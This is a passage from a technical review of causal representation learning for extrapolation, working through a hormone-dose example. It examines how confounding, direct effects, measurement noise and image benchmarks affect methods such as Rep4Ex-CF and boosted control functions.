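
The functions l and λ also cannot be separated when there are fewer actions than hidden variables. In an example from Gnecco and colleagues, a single action A affects two hidden variables, Z₁ = A + V₁ and Z₂ = A + V₂, with l(Z) = Z₁ and λ(V) = V₁. The sum Z₁ + V₁ always equals (2Z₁ − Z₂) + V₂, so l(Z) = 2Z₁ − Z₂ with λ(V) = V₂ fits equally well.

For the average outcome at a new action, this ambiguity is harmless. The two candidates for l differ by Z₁ − Z₂, which equals V₁ − V₂ and so does not depend on the action. Both give an average of a\*. (The encoder is another matter, since its theorem does need enough actions.)

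Gnecco and colleagues use such unaffected quantities to solve the related problem of predicting an individual outcome from measured Z when the distribution of actions has changed and the new actions are unknown. For example, a second hospital might record hormone levels but not doses, and prescribe more of the drug. Their boosted control function is l(Z) plus the best prediction of λ(V) from the combinations of Z that the action cannot change. In the example, if V₁ and V₂ are independent with equal variance, the function is Z₁ + (Z₁ − Z₂)/2. Gnecco and colleagues prove that this function has the smallest worst-case squared error under a model like the one above, provided the possible shifts are large enough.

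In simulations with ten measured variables, five exogenous variables and 1,000 observations, the exogenous variables were up to ten times as spread out in testing as in training. The boosted control function's error stayed roughly constant, while an ordinary random forest's error rose, especially when the shifts could occur in many directions. Without any shift, the ordinary forest was often better, consistent with the training errors of 0.45 and 1 in the earlier example. However, the simulation design favoured the boosted control function. The true l was a decision tree and the method fitted it with a random forest, so a constant default outside the training data was correct. The noise was normal, which made λ linear, and the method fitted λ with a linear regression.

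Gnecco and colleagues also predicted California house values from data on 20,640 small areas, using latitude and longitude as the exogenous variables. They trained on some regions and tested on others. The boosted control function had clearly lower error than ordinary boosted trees in three of the splits, such as training on the north and testing on the south, and about the same error in the rest.

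### The test of Rep4Ex-CF

Saengkyongam and colleagues repeated their one-dimensional simulation at its widest range of actions, −1.2 to 1.2, with different strengths of confounding. They drew U and V from a joint normal distribution with unit variances and correlation ρ, which they set to 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Rep4Ex-CF extrapolated about equally well at all four values.

Only the higher values of ρ are a demanding test of the method. If M0 is 1, leaving out the control variable would bias the prediction at a\* = 3 by about 0.2, 1.1 and 2.0 for the three nonzero values of ρ. The true curve of average outcomes contains a wave with an amplitude of 6, so an error of 0.2 would be hard to see in a plot. The good result at ρ = 0.9 is evidence that the correction works, but Saengkyongam and colleagues report no run without the control variable to measure its contribution.

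Joint normality also makes this an easy case, because E[U | V] is then exactly ρ·V. The main simulations used harder forms of confounding. In one dimension, U was V³/5 plus noise, and with 2, 4 or 10 hidden variables, it was a small neural network applied to V, plus noise. Rep4Ex-CF outperformed the ordinary network in all of these simulations, but each used a single form of confounding at a fixed strength. With ten hidden variables, the regression has to separate two unknown functions of ten inputs each, and the simulations do not show how much confounding it can tolerate in that case.

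All of these simulations also assign actions at random, and the actions affect the outcome only through Z. Real applications may violate either assumption, with very different consequences.

### Direct effects of the action

Suppose the injection itself causes pain, adding 0.5 points to the score per unit of dose. The model forbids such a direct effect, but the prediction survives. Gnecco and colleagues show why, for a general linear effect β·A. If M0 is invertible, A = M0⁻¹(Z − V), so

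Y = [l(Z) + β·M0⁻¹·Z] + [U − β·M0⁻¹·V].

The first bracket depends only on Z, and the second is a new remainder with mean zero (if V has mean zero). The data therefore fit the original model with a different outcome function and remainder, and the additive regression estimates these instead. In the trial, the outcome function gains 0.25·Z and the control function loses 0.25·V. At dose 3 the method would predict 38.5, the original 37 plus 1.5 points of pain. The control variable is necessary here even if no illness affects both the level and the score, because the new remainder depends on V.

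This does not always work when there are more actions than hidden variables. Suppose two drugs raise the same hormone equally, but only one hurts when injected. We can recover the total dose from Z and V, but not how much of it came from the painful drug.

A nonlinear direct effect causes errors even with one action. If M0 is 1 and the direct effect is A², it equals Z² − 2ZV + V². No sum of a function of Z and a function of V can reproduce the product term −2ZV. With A uniform between −1.2 and 1.2 and V standard normal, the best additive fit with quadratic terms captures only 9% of the effect. At a\* = 3, it predicts that the direct effect adds 1.2 to the average outcome, but the true contribution is 9. Gnecco and colleagues list non-additive effects of the exogenous variable as an open problem for their method.

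The correction also fails if the illness responds to the drug. Kim and Petrin show that Newey and colleagues' estimator can be biased when the average error depends on the instrument, even after allowing for V. This could happen in the trial if higher doses relieved some of the illness's other symptoms. Randomisation does not prevent it, because the dose itself would change U.

### Actions that share a cause with the hidden variables

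Suppose doctors choose the doses and tend to give more to patients whose hormone levels are already high. A and V are then dependent, so regressing Z on A gives a slope of M0 + Cov(A, V)/Var(A) instead of M0.

Suppose the doses are uniform between 0 and 1, and V has mean 0 and variance 1 and rises by 0.5 on average per unit of dose. The estimated slope is then 2.5 instead of 2. At dose 3, the fitted line gives an average level of 7.25 instead of 6, and a method that used the exact l would predict an average score of 53.5 instead of 37.

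The data may not reveal this. If the rest of V is independent of the dose, and U is independent of both, the doctors' data look exactly like data from a randomised trial in which M0 is 2.5. The encoder satisfies linear invariance, the residuals have the same distribution at every dose, and adjusting for the control variable changes nothing. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias. The regression of the score on the dose, which was safe in the randomised trial, is now biased inside the support as well as outside it.

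Randomisation rules out a shared cause, but it does not guarantee that V has the same distribution at every dose. If some patients respond to the drug more strongly than others, levels vary more at high doses. *Identification in Triangular Systems* points out that the residual is then no longer the right control variable, and describes using a patient's rank among patients with the same instrument value instead. Ranks can remove confounding at doses within the support, but they do not determine how widely levels would spread at dose 3.

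### Changing the hidden variable instead of the action

*Learning Treatment Representations for Downstream Instrumental Variable Regression* deals with the same kind of confounding, but its goal is to change the hidden variables rather than the action. Its method, IRAE, translates a beneficial change in the hidden variables back into a change in high-dimensional features, such as records of a patient's care. The method uses the action only as an instrument and does not need it when the change is made.

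This goal makes direct effects more harmful. If injections cause pain, the method would estimate l(z) + 0.25·z as the effect of the level. That function gives correct predictions for new doses, but not for a diet that raises the hormone level without injections. The encoder can create the same problem by dropping a feature that the action changes and that affects the outcome. Part of the action's effect then bypasses the representation, and the regression attributes it to the variables that remain. IRAE uses the instrument when training the encoder to avoid this.

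To remove the confounding, IRAE solves E[Y − h(Z) | A] = 0 for the outcome function h, without using V as an input. When h is linear, its slope is Cov(Y, A)/Cov(Z, A), which is correct in the example with ρ = 0.9. Han notes that when h is nonlinear, this approach leads to an ill-posed inverse problem that the control variable avoids.

IRAE's assumptions about the action and the features are close to those of Saengkyongam and colleagues, but the part of the features that the action does not affect may also influence the outcome's remainder. The guarantee is local and does not cover large changes. A small enough step in the estimated direction improves the average outcome, up to an error that grows with the square of the step size.

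For a fully linear model, the study gives a simpler method that keeps only the directions in which the instrument moves the features. Over 100 repetitions, the study compared this method with principal components, which keep the directions of greatest variation. With 500 features and independent hidden sources, the two methods raised the outcome about equally, by 1.04 and 1.01. When the components of V were correlated, the instrument-based method raised it by 1.70 and principal components by 0.90, although results varied widely between repetitions.

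Another experiment used coloured handwritten digits, with brightness as the outcome. The instruments and hidden confounders set the colours. With 10,000 images, IRAE's full-sized change raised brightness by 1.10 on average, while the change found with an ordinary autoencoder left the images 0.47 darker than the originals. With 1,000 images, every method left them darker, partly because the decoders darkened images even when no change was applied.

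These experiments provide limited evidence about confounding. The simulations with correlated sources vary how the hidden variables depend on each other, but not how strongly V is related to the outcome's remainder. In the digit experiment, brightness is the sum of the three colour values, so the hidden confounders affect it only through colour. The experiment tests whether the encoder can find colour among the shapes of the digits, which is a different problem from removing the bias in E[Y | Z].

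## Observation noise and the assumption of noiseless mixing

The correction for confounding is exact only if the blood readings contain no measurement error. A real assay gives slightly different results for the same blood, and some of that error ends up in the encoder's output and in everything the clinic calculates from it.

### Variation before mixing and noise after it

Variation in V helps extrapolation because it enters before the mixing function, so a patient with a large V really has a high hormone level. Measurement noise enters after the mixing function, so it changes the readings but not the hormone level or the score.

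In the earlier example, A is uniform between −1 and 1, V is standard normal and M0 is 1. Among 10,000 observations, we expect about 42 to have a true level Z above 3. If the encoder returns Z plus an independent normal error with variance 1, we expect about 246 observations to have an output above 3, but at least 204 of these have a true level below 3. The data therefore seem to cover high levels well, even though most of the high scores belong to patients with lower levels.

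### Where the proof uses exact inversion

Saengkyongam and colleagues assume that X = g0(Z) and rely on this assumption in three steps. First, in their identification proof, they write the encoder's output as h(Z), a function of the hidden variables alone. Second, the residuals from regressing that output on the action therefore equal V, up to units. Third, in the outcome regression, they treat knowing the output as equivalent to knowing Z. All three steps fail if X = g0(Z) + ε.

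The one-to-one constraint also fails, because independent noise in ten readings scatters them through all ten dimensions, and no continuous function can map ten dimensions one-to-one to fewer. *Nonparametric Factor Analysis and Beyond* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes this fact as a lemma.

Part of the theorem survives, however. Suppose the noise is independent of the dose and of V, and let h̄(z) = E[φ(g0(z) + ε)] be the average output for patients with level z. Linear invariance concerns only averages, so it becomes

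E[h̄(M0·a + V)] = W·a + α, for every a in the support.

The three steps of the proof apply to h̄ just as they did to h, so h̄ is affine. A linearly invariant encoder therefore returns

φ(X) = H·Z + c + error,

where the error averages zero at every level. Its spread may vary with the level, and the constraints no longer guarantee that H is invertible.

Such an encoder need not be the inverse of g0. Suppose a reading is zero at the normal hormone level and increases with the level, by 1 per unit below normal and by 0.5 per unit above. The inverse doubles positive readings and leaves negative ones unchanged. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, the inverse overestimates the level of a patient at the normal level by 0.4σ on average, because it doubles only the positive errors. This bias disappears far from the normal level. The average output is therefore a nonlinear function of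 the level, so the exact inverse violates linear invariance.

Strong noise can even cause the encoder to learn the noise instead of the hidden variable. Suppose there are two readings, one equal to Z, with variance 4/3 as in the example above, and one that is pure noise with variance 4. The encoder has a single output. If it returns Z, the decoder cannot reconstruct the noise and the squared error is 4, whereas returning the noise gives an error of only 4/3. The linear invariance penalty doesn't rule out returning the noise, since the noise has the same average at every dose. The training loss of Rep4Ex-CF is thus lower for an encoder that ignores the hormone. An analyst could still notice this, because the fitted slope W would be close to zero.

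### What noise does to the outcome regression

In a favourable case, the encoder returns Z + ε, where ε is normal with variance s² and independent of everything else. If V is normal with variance 1, the clinic's estimate V̂ = V + ε has variance 1 + s².

Among patients with V̂ = v, the true V is normal with mean κv and variance κs², where κ = 1/(1 + s²). The estimate exaggerates, so the best guess of V shrinks it towards zero. The dose is independent of V, U and ε, which gives

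E[Y | A = a, V̂ = v] = E[l(M0·a + V) | V̂ = v] + E[U | V̂ = v] = l_s(M0·a + κv) + λ_s(v).

Here l_s(t), a smoothed version of l(t), is the average of l(t + e) over normal e with variance κs², and λ_s(v) is the average of U when V̂ = v.

Although V̂ is a noisy measure of V, the confounding term is still a function of v alone, so it causes no problem. The smoothed function l_s does cause one, because Rep4Ex-CF fits a sum ν(ω) + ψ(v), where ω = M0·a + v is the encoder's output, and in terms of ω the smoothed function is l_s(ω − (1 − κ)v), whose argument includes both ω and v.

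If l is a straight line, this expression splits into a part in ω and a part in v, and the regression recovers the correct slope. Regressing the score on the encoder's output alone gives a slope of 4/7 instead of 1 when l(z) = z, s = 1 and there is no confounding, because noise in a regressor flattens the fitted line. The control variable removes both this bias and the bias from confounding.

If l is curved, the expression generally can't be written as a function of ω plus a function of v. That would require its mixed derivative in ω and v, which is −(1 − κ)·l_s″, to be zero everywhere.

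### A quadratic outcome

Let l(z) = z², M0 = 1 and s = 1, with A uniform between −1 and 1. Then κ = ½, and the average score given a and v is (a + v/2)² plus a function of v. The part that depends on the dose is

a² + a·v.

Suppose the analyst fits a quadratic with curvature c for the outcome function ν and leaves ψ completely free. The linear term of ν is zero by symmetry, and ψ absorbs everything that depends only on v. What remains of c·(a + v)² is

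c·a² + 2c·a·v.

Matching the first term requires c = 1, and matching the second requires c = ½. Least squares compromises according to how much each term varies. The variance of a² is 4/45 and that of a·v is 2/3, so the regression minimises

(1 − c)²·4/45 + (1 − 2c)²·2/3.

The solution is c = 16/31, or about 0.52. The fitted curvature is close to ½ because the product term varies far more than the square.

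The average outcome in training is 4/3, so the prediction formula gives c·(a\*² − 1/3) + 4/3, while the true value is a\*² + 1. At a = 1 the method predicts 1.68 instead of 2, and at a\* = 3 it predicts 5.8 instead of 10. These values assume unlimited data, so adding patients would not improve the predictions.

For other noise levels, the same calculation gives c = 16/(16 + 15s²).

| Standard deviation s of the encoder's error | Fitted curvature (true: 1) | Prediction at a = 1 (true: 2) | Prediction at a\* = 3 (true: 10) |
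|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 1.87 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 1.68 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 1.47 | 3.2 |

More readings per patient help. If the panel has 100 readings, each equal to Z plus its own independent error with variance 1, their average has an error with s = 0.1, and the prediction at 3 is nearly right. Errors that all the readings share do not average out. If a patient diluted the whole sample by drinking a lot of water before the test, a larger panel would only give a more precise estimate of the diluted value.

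A wider range of doses helps less. With s = 1 and actions between −5 and 5, the fitted curvature is still only 0.73, and a\* = 3 is now inside the training range, so it no longer tests extrapolation.

With enough patients, an analyst could detect the mistake within the training range by comparing Rep4Ex-CF with a direct regression of the score on the dose. The regression is unbiased there and would give 2 at a = 1, where Rep4Ex-CF gives 1.68. The analyst might not be able to tell from this difference that noise was the cause.

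If the analyst knows the noise variance, the bias in this example is easy to correct. Replacing the encoder's output with M0·a + κv in the regression gives a curvature of exactly 1, and averaging the fitted function over M0·a\* + κv for all patients gives 10 at a\* = 3. The scores also contain information about κ, since the coefficient of a·v is 2κ times that of a². But the correction depends on V and the noise both being normal, and a wrong value of κ leaves part of the bias. For example, an analyst who assumed half the true noise variance would predict 7.3 instead of 10.

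In the table, the error falls smoothly to zero as the noise does, but *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2025) shows that some identification results are not robust to even arbitrarily small misspecification. It also shows that the hidden variables can be recovered up to a linear map and a small error when the mixing function is close to a local isometry, meaning that it nearly preserves distances between neighbouring points. The hormone model does not require its mixing function to have this property.

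### The noise test of Rep4Ex-CF

In one experiment, Saengkyongam and colleagues added independent normal noise with standard deviation 1, 2 or 4 to the features, in a setting similar to their one-dimensional simulation. Rep4Ex-CF still extrapolated beyond the training support when the noise was moderate. They conclude that it may be possible to relax the noiseless assumption, but offer no theorem for the noisy case.

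It is hard to tell how severe the test was, because the published description does not give the scale of the noiseless features and the signal-to-noise ratio cannot be computed from σ alone. A noise standard deviation of 4 is negligible if those features vary by hundreds and overwhelming if they vary by 1.

The design of the mixing function allows a rough estimate of how large the noise is relative to the signal. The function has three hidden layers of 16 units, with weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. If we ignore bias terms and the small slope of the leaky units, the root-mean-square size of a feature over many such random networks is about 2.5 times that of Z. If the actions ran from −1.2 to 1.2, the standard deviation would be about 1.2 for Z and about 3 for a feature. By this estimate, noise with σ = 1 is mild and noise with σ = 4 is larger than the signal. However, random networks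 differ a lot, and the ones in the experiment may have been far from the average.

The effect of the encoder's noise also depends on the outcome function, which is −2z + 10·sin(z) in the one-dimensional simulation. By the derivation above, the noise need not bias the linear term. Only the sine term is at risk, so a prediction that follows the general downward trend is weak evidence of robustness to noise.

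The rule for choosing λ allows the reconstruction error to rise by up to 20%, so noise also loosens the rule. Without noise, a good autoencoder's error is close to zero, and so is the allowed increase. With two features, one hidden variable and σ = 4, a decoder that traces a smooth curve leaves an error of about 16, the variance of the noise across the curve. The rule then allows about 3 more units of error, some of which could come from losing the signal.

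### Removing noise from the distribution

Additive noise blurs the distribution of the readings, and if we know the blur, we can in principle undo it. When the noise is independent of everything else, the characteristic function of the readings is a product:

E[exp(iω·X) | A = a] = E[exp(iω·g0(Z)) | A = a] · E[exp(iω·ε)].

Dividing by the last factor gives the characteristic function of the noiseless readings, and so their distribution at every dose. This step, called deconvolution, requires the last factor to be nonzero almost everywhere, which is true of normal noise.

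*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) uses this deconvolution step in its identification theorem, which allows additive noise, X = f(Z) + ε. The theorem recovers each hidden source only up to an unknown nonlinear function, which is not enough for extrapolation. But the deconvolution step does not depend on that part of the theorem, and von Kügelgen and colleagues cite it to argue that their own model with additive noise reduces to the noiseless case.

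If the noise is also independent of the scores, the same division should work for the joint distribution of readings and scores at each dose in the hormone trial. The data then determine what a trial with perfect assays would have found, and the theorems of Saengkyongam and colleagues apply to that hypothetical trial. So the average score at dose 3 is identifiable despite the noise if the noise distribution is known.

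Deconvolution cannot recover each patient's level. In the example with s = 1, a patient with V̂ = 2 has a true V with mean 1 and variance ½, so it probably lies between −0.4 and 2.4. Observing more patients improves our estimate of the distribution of V but does not narrow this range. Rep4Ex-CF puts individual encoder outputs into its regressions, so the method as it stands gains nothing from the identification argument. To benefit from that argument, a method would have to fit distributions, as a variational autoencoder does.

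Deconvolution is also very sensitive to sampling error. With 10,000 observations, an estimated characteristic function is off by about 0.01. If the noise is standard normal, we have to divide this error by exp(−ω²/2):

| Frequency ω | Size of the noise factor | Error after dividing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 30 |

A characteristic function never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so the estimate is almost useless at ω = 3 and completely useless at ω = 4. Reducing the error at ω = 4 to 0.1 would take about 900 million observations. High frequencies matter here because noiseless readings lie exactly on a curve or surface, and describing such a sharp distribution requires them. We could ignore them for a smooth distribution, because its characteristic function is close to zero at high frequencies.

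Some recent finite-sample theory avoids the problem by leaving out noise. *Beyond identifiability* proves error bounds for learning the hidden variables and the causal relations between them, but assumes that the readings X are an exact linear function of the hidden variables Z, X = B·Z. The one earlier set of error bounds that it cites, with errors that shrink as the inverse fourth root of the sample size, makes the same assumption.

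### When the noise distribution is unknown

Hälvä, Le Corff and colleagues (2021) object in *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* that the earlier framework requires knowing the noise distribution exactly. A clinic might get this distribution from the assay's manufacturer, or by testing the same blood many times, but often it will not have it. In the hormone example, if the encoder's residuals are normal with variance 2, we cannot determine from the readings and doses alone whether V accounts for half of that variance or nearly all of it.

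They solve this with repeated observations. Suppose the clinic tests each patient at two visits. If the hormone level persists between visits but the assay errors are independent, anything the two sets of readings share comes from the level. In the simplest case, the level is the same at both visits. The covariance of the two encoder outputs among patients on the same dose is then the variance of V, and the rest of each output's variance is noise.

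Hälvä and colleagues prove a much more general version, in which the noiseless data may change between observations as long as they remain dependent. The noise can have any distribution, even one without a finite mean. The noiseless data must not have tails much heavier than a normal distribution's or contain an independent normal component in any direction. The last condition is needed because the data would look the same whether a normal fluctuation that is new at each visit was a real change in the patient or an error in the assay.

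This theorem concerns only the removal of noise. A second theorem then recovers the mixing function, again up to an unknown nonlinear function of each hidden variable. The first theorem is the useful one for extrapolation because it applies to any system observed under additive noise. A clinic could use it instead of relying on a known noise distribution and obtain linearity from the doses, as before, but the division would still be unstable.

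### Treating noise as extra hidden variables

Another option is to treat the noise as part of Z. If Z includes every source of variation, X is again an exact function of Z, and the noiseless theory seems to apply. Von Kügelgen and colleagues mention this option for their model of gene perturbations, in which the noise would become additional hidden variables that the perturbations do not affect. They warn that adding these variables makes their diversity condition harder to satisfy, because it requires as many linearly independent shifts as there are hidden variables.

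Taken literally, the condition cannot be satisfied if no perturbation influences the noise. The matrix of shifts then has a row of zeros for every noise variable, so it cannot have full row rank however many perturbations we add. The same is true of M0 in the hormone model. To satisfy the condition, the experimenter would need actions that shift the noise itself, such as running the assay at several temperatures, and these shifts would also have to be linear.

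Without such actions, linear invariance doesn't keep noise out of the encoder's output. Suppose X determines both the level Z and a noise variable E with mean zero. Then the outputs Z, Z + E and Z·(1 + E/2) all have the same average at every dose. The encoder can therefore satisfy linear invariance while mixing noise into its estimate of the level, which biases the regression as described above.

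The mixing function must also be one-to-one. One hormone level and ten separate assay errors make eleven hidden variables, which ten readings cannot determine. So this approach can represent a disturbance that many features share, such as the lighting in a photograph, but not independent noise in every feature. In the simulations of von Kügelgen and colleagues, which include a range of noise levels, two features depend on the two hidden variables and eight contain only noise, so the number of hidden variables, including noise, equals the number of features.

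*Learning Treatment Representations for Downstream Instrumental Variable Regression* likewise assumes that the features correspond one-to-one to the part that the action affects and the part that it does not. This assumption covers the shape of a handwritten digit but not sensor noise in every pixel, which is normal in real images such as those from the optical experiment. Hälvä and colleagues have a different criticism of the general practice of letting hidden variables absorb the noise, arguing that it is poorly suited to the kind of denoising that applications often need.

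### Noise that is not additive

Deconvolution relies on additive noise, but the noise in many instruments isn't additive. An assay's error may grow with the concentration, and a test that returns only "positive" or "negative" has no additive error.

Zheng and colleagues allow X = f(Z, ε), where the noise ε can take any form, depend on the hidden variables Z and make f impossible to invert. However, they require the features to fall into three groups that are independent of each other given Z. Results from three laboratories that analyse separate blood samples from the same patient might meet this condition. They use the approach to estimate true economic growth from alternative measurements, including internet searches and the brightness of lights at night.

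The groups must also be informative enough that, roughly, any change in the distribution of levels changes the distribution of readings, and two different levels never produce identical distributions in the third group. The features then determine Z up to an unknown invertible function. Under further conditions, they determine each hidden variable separately, again up to such a function. The result therefore removes the assumption of noiseless mixing but leaves the problem of curvature, because Z³ would be as acceptable as Z.

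This work builds on an older theorem by Hu and Schennach, which removes the remaining ambiguity by also assuming that some known summary of the readings in one group, such as their mean or median, equals the true level. For the clinic, this means that one assay has to be correct on average, however noisy it is, and the other two groups need no calibration.

Linear doses could play the same role. If three groups of readings determine the level up to an invertible function, the clinic can look for the version whose average is a straight line in the dose. The proof by Saengkyongam and colleagues suggests that only affine versions qualify, given their conditions on V and on the smoothness of the invertible function. This would give affine identifiability under almost arbitrary noise, but it would combine two inversions that are both sensitive to small errors.

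*Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions* (Cui and Xu, 2026) studies yes-or-no measurements. Given the hidden variables z, the p tests are independent, and test j is positive with probability f(β_j + α_j·z), where f is a known increasing function such as the logistic curve. The analyst does not know the coefficients or the distribution of z.

They prove that exact identification fails for almost every choice of coefficients. For any small change in the coefficients, some change in the distribution of Z keeps the distribution of test results exactly the same. The new distribution of Z can have the same mean, variance and any fixed number of further moments as the old one, so knowing those would not help.

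However, the ambiguity is small. Under regularity conditions, once we standardise Z and allow for rotations, two sets of coefficients that fit equally well differ by at most C·exp(−c·(log p)²) for some constants C and c. This bound shrinks faster than any inverse power of p. Estimates can therefore approach the truth as the numbers of patients and tests both grow, even though no finite panel identifies the model exactly.

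This is encouraging for noisy measurements in general, since it replaces an impossible requirement with one for more tests per patient. But Cui and Xu assume far more about the mixing than Saengkyongam and colleagues do. They take f as known and assume that each test depends on a weighted sum of the hidden variables.

Their result also concerns the coefficients and the distribution of Z, whereas extrapolation depends heavily on extreme levels, where such tests give little information about the individual patient. Suppose a panel has 100 tests, each positive with logistic probability 1/(1 + exp(−z)). At level 6, about 78% of patients test positive on all 100, and at level 8 about 97% do. For most patients the panel therefore cannot distinguish the two levels, although with l(z) = z² their expected scores are 36 and 64. Tests with higher thresholds would separate them, but a clinic that designed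 its panel for ordinary doses would have little reason to include such tests.

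## Tests on images whose true causes are known

An experimenter who controls the lighting of a photograph, or a programmer who renders a scene, knows the true causes of every image. Researchers can therefore use images to check directly what they have to assume in the hormone trial, where the clinic doesn't know its patients' hormone levels.

Recovery tests measure whether a method finds the causes behind images like those in training, while held-out tests measure whether a model still answers correctly when a cause takes values that were excluded from training. Success at recovery does not guarantee success on held-out values, as the encoder that returned the cube of the hormone level showed.

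### A light tunnel with five controls

For *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge used a light tunnel, which is a chamber containing a coloured light source, two rotating polarising filters and a camera behind them. They controlled five inputs: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. Each causal representation learning method had to recover these inputs from the camera's images, in one case with the help of light and angle sensors.

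The images contain enough information to determine all five inputs. The brightness depends only on the difference between the two filter angles, because the light that passes both filters is proportional to cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), apart from a small leak. But reflections off the filter frames form a halo at the edge of the image, which reveals each angle separately. An ordinary network trained with the true inputs as labels recovers all five from new images.

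The images are also noisy. The light source flickers 2,000 times a second, the camera adds errors, and the filter angles change the relative strength of these two sources of noise. This noise is not additive, so the deconvolution argument for removing noise does not apply.

To find out how much such imperfections matter, the study repeated each test with a deterministic simulator, which uses a small neural network to compute an image from the same five inputs. The table shows averages over five random starts for two of the three methods.

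| Method and score | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive CRL: mean correlation with the true causes (best: 1) | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive CRL: errors in the causal graph (best: 0) | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: average R² for the matching cause (best: 1) | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS: largest R² for a different cause (best: 0) | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The mean correlation coefficient is the average correlation between the true causes and the learned variables, with each cause paired with one variable so that the pairs correlate as strongly as possible. The graph error is the number of differences between the true and estimated arrows from one cause to another.

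Of the three methods, contrastive CRL makes the assumptions closest to those of Rep4Ex-CF. It assumes the mixing is noiseless and learns from interventions that shift the mean of one cause at a time. Given 10,000 images from each of six conditions, it did fairly well on the simulated images but failed on the real ones, where different random starts produced very different causal graphs.

Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise in the mixing. They suggest that it needs to detect interventions in the hidden variables, which is a delicate statistical problem even without noise. But the comparison does not fully isolate noise, because the small neural network that produces the simulated images may also leave out fine details that real images have. Adding artificial noise to the simulated images would show how much of the drop comes from noise alone.

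The other two methods also failed without noise, so their failures are weak evidence about the real mixing process. CITRIS learns from sequences of images and a record of which input the experimenter changed at each step. Its theory allows for noisy observations, but it recovered almost nothing from either data set. However, Gamella and colleagues left out a model-selection step from the original method because it requires knowing the true causes.

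Multiview CRL, the third method, compares different measurements made at the same time and keeps the causes that they share. It recovered the three colours from the images and the light sensors, even though different colours can give similar sensor readings, which violates one of its assumptions. It did not recover the filter angles from the images and the angle sensors, although this task looks easier because each sensor reports its angle almost directly. The sensor encoder learned how the readings relate to the angles, but the image encoder did not find the angles in the images. A network with the same architecture can find them when it trains on labels. The results were similar on simulated data.

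Gamella and colleagues later corrected the paper after discussions with Francesco Locatello, a co-author of the multiview method, and others. The new version clarifies that different inputs always give different images, which matters because no method could recover an angle that didn't affect the image. It also fixes a statement about the R² score used for the multiview method.

The study does not include Rep4Ex-CF and does not test predictions at new input values. It also draws the inputs from an artificial distribution that suits each method, so only the mixing is real. Success in the tunnel would therefore not show that a method works elsewhere, but a method that fails in the tunnel will probably also fail on more complicated systems.

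### Realistic scenes without sensor noise

The images and videos in *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) come from rendering software, so they look realistic but have no sensor noise. Its 24 scenes range from a person in a room to city traffic, and most have between 3 and about 100 causes.

One experiment tested four methods on three scenes that were not designed to fit the methods' assumptions: a ball on a slope, a cylinder on a spring and the refraction of light. One method relies on changes between conditions and needs more than the four available, while another assumes that few causes affect each other. The table shows averages over the three scenes.

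| Method | Mean correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true causes | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient change between conditions | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Sparse mechanisms | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Three of the methods had high R², which shows that they kept most of the information about the causes, but none separated the causes well. On two video scenes, five methods designed for sequences had mean correlations between 0.17 and 0.25. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap between R² and correlation for contrastive learning, with R² values of 0.92 and 0.94 and correlations of 0.36 and 0.62 in two tests.

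Neither the mean correlation with the true causes nor the R² of a flexible regression measures whether a representation stays linear in those causes outside the training range, which extrapolation requires. Suppose there are four independent causes, each with a standard normal distribution. One encoder returns four different mixtures of them, each half the sum of all four causes with some signs reversed. Another returns the cube of each cause. The cubes have a higher mean correlation with the causes (0.77) than the mixtures do (0.5), but only the mixtures stay linear in the causes outside the training range. A flexible regression can recover the causes from either encoder's output, so both could have an R² of 1.

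Extrapolation therefore remains possible despite the low correlations in *CausalVerse*, but the high R² values are not evidence for it. A linear regression would distinguish the two encoders, with an R² of 1 for the mixtures and 0.6 for the cubes, although a milder curve could still go undetected.

Chen and colleagues also tested how much the assumptions matter. The method that relies on changes between conditions had a clearly higher mean correlation when they rendered enough conditions for it. When they gave it wrong condition labels, its R² fell to −6.8, far worse than always guessing the average. Rep4Ex-CF depends similarly on the recorded actions, so errors in those records could also seriously harm its results.

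### Held-out sizes, positions and colours

Webb, Dulberg and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation*, measured how accuracy falls with distance from the training range. They used analogy puzzles made from pictures of a green square that varied in size, brightness and position. For example, if the second square is larger than the first, the network has to choose a fourth square that is larger than the third by the same amount. It chooses from seven options, so guessing gives 14% accuracy.

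Webb and colleagues divided the 42 levels of each property into six regions of seven. Region 1 contained small, dim squares near the upper left corner, and region 6 contained large, bright ones near the lower right. The networks trained only on region 1. The table shows their accuracy in per cent, averaged over eight networks per method.

| Method | Region 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
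| No normalisation | 94.8 | 23.9 | 23.4 | 19.1 | 17.8 | 16.7 |
| Normalisation over small batches | 83.4 | 56.1 | 51.7 | 50.5 | 47.0 | 46.3 |
| Normalisation within each puzzle | 99.1 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 72.5 | 71.7 | 61.6 |

Without normalisation, accuracy was already close to chance in region 2. The most successful method normalises the encoder's outputs for the four squares in a puzzle by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. If the encoder returns size, a puzzle with sizes 10, 12, 13 and 15 becomes identical to one with sizes 40, 42, 43 and 45, so the rest of the network receives inputs like those it was trained on.

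This requires the encoder's output to keep rising in a straight line outside region 1, as Rep4Ex-CF also requires. Webb and colleagues found that training with this normalisation encouraged such outputs, although no term in the training loss directly enforced them. The outputs were still far from a perfect straight line, as the fall to 61.6% shows. In a second test, they multiplied all the levels by up to six, and accuracy fell from 98.8% to 48.7%.

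The method also depends on grouping the right objects together. When Webb and colleagues normalised over groups of five squares instead of four, so that each group mixed two puzzles, accuracy was 55.3% in region 1 and 31.6% in region 6.

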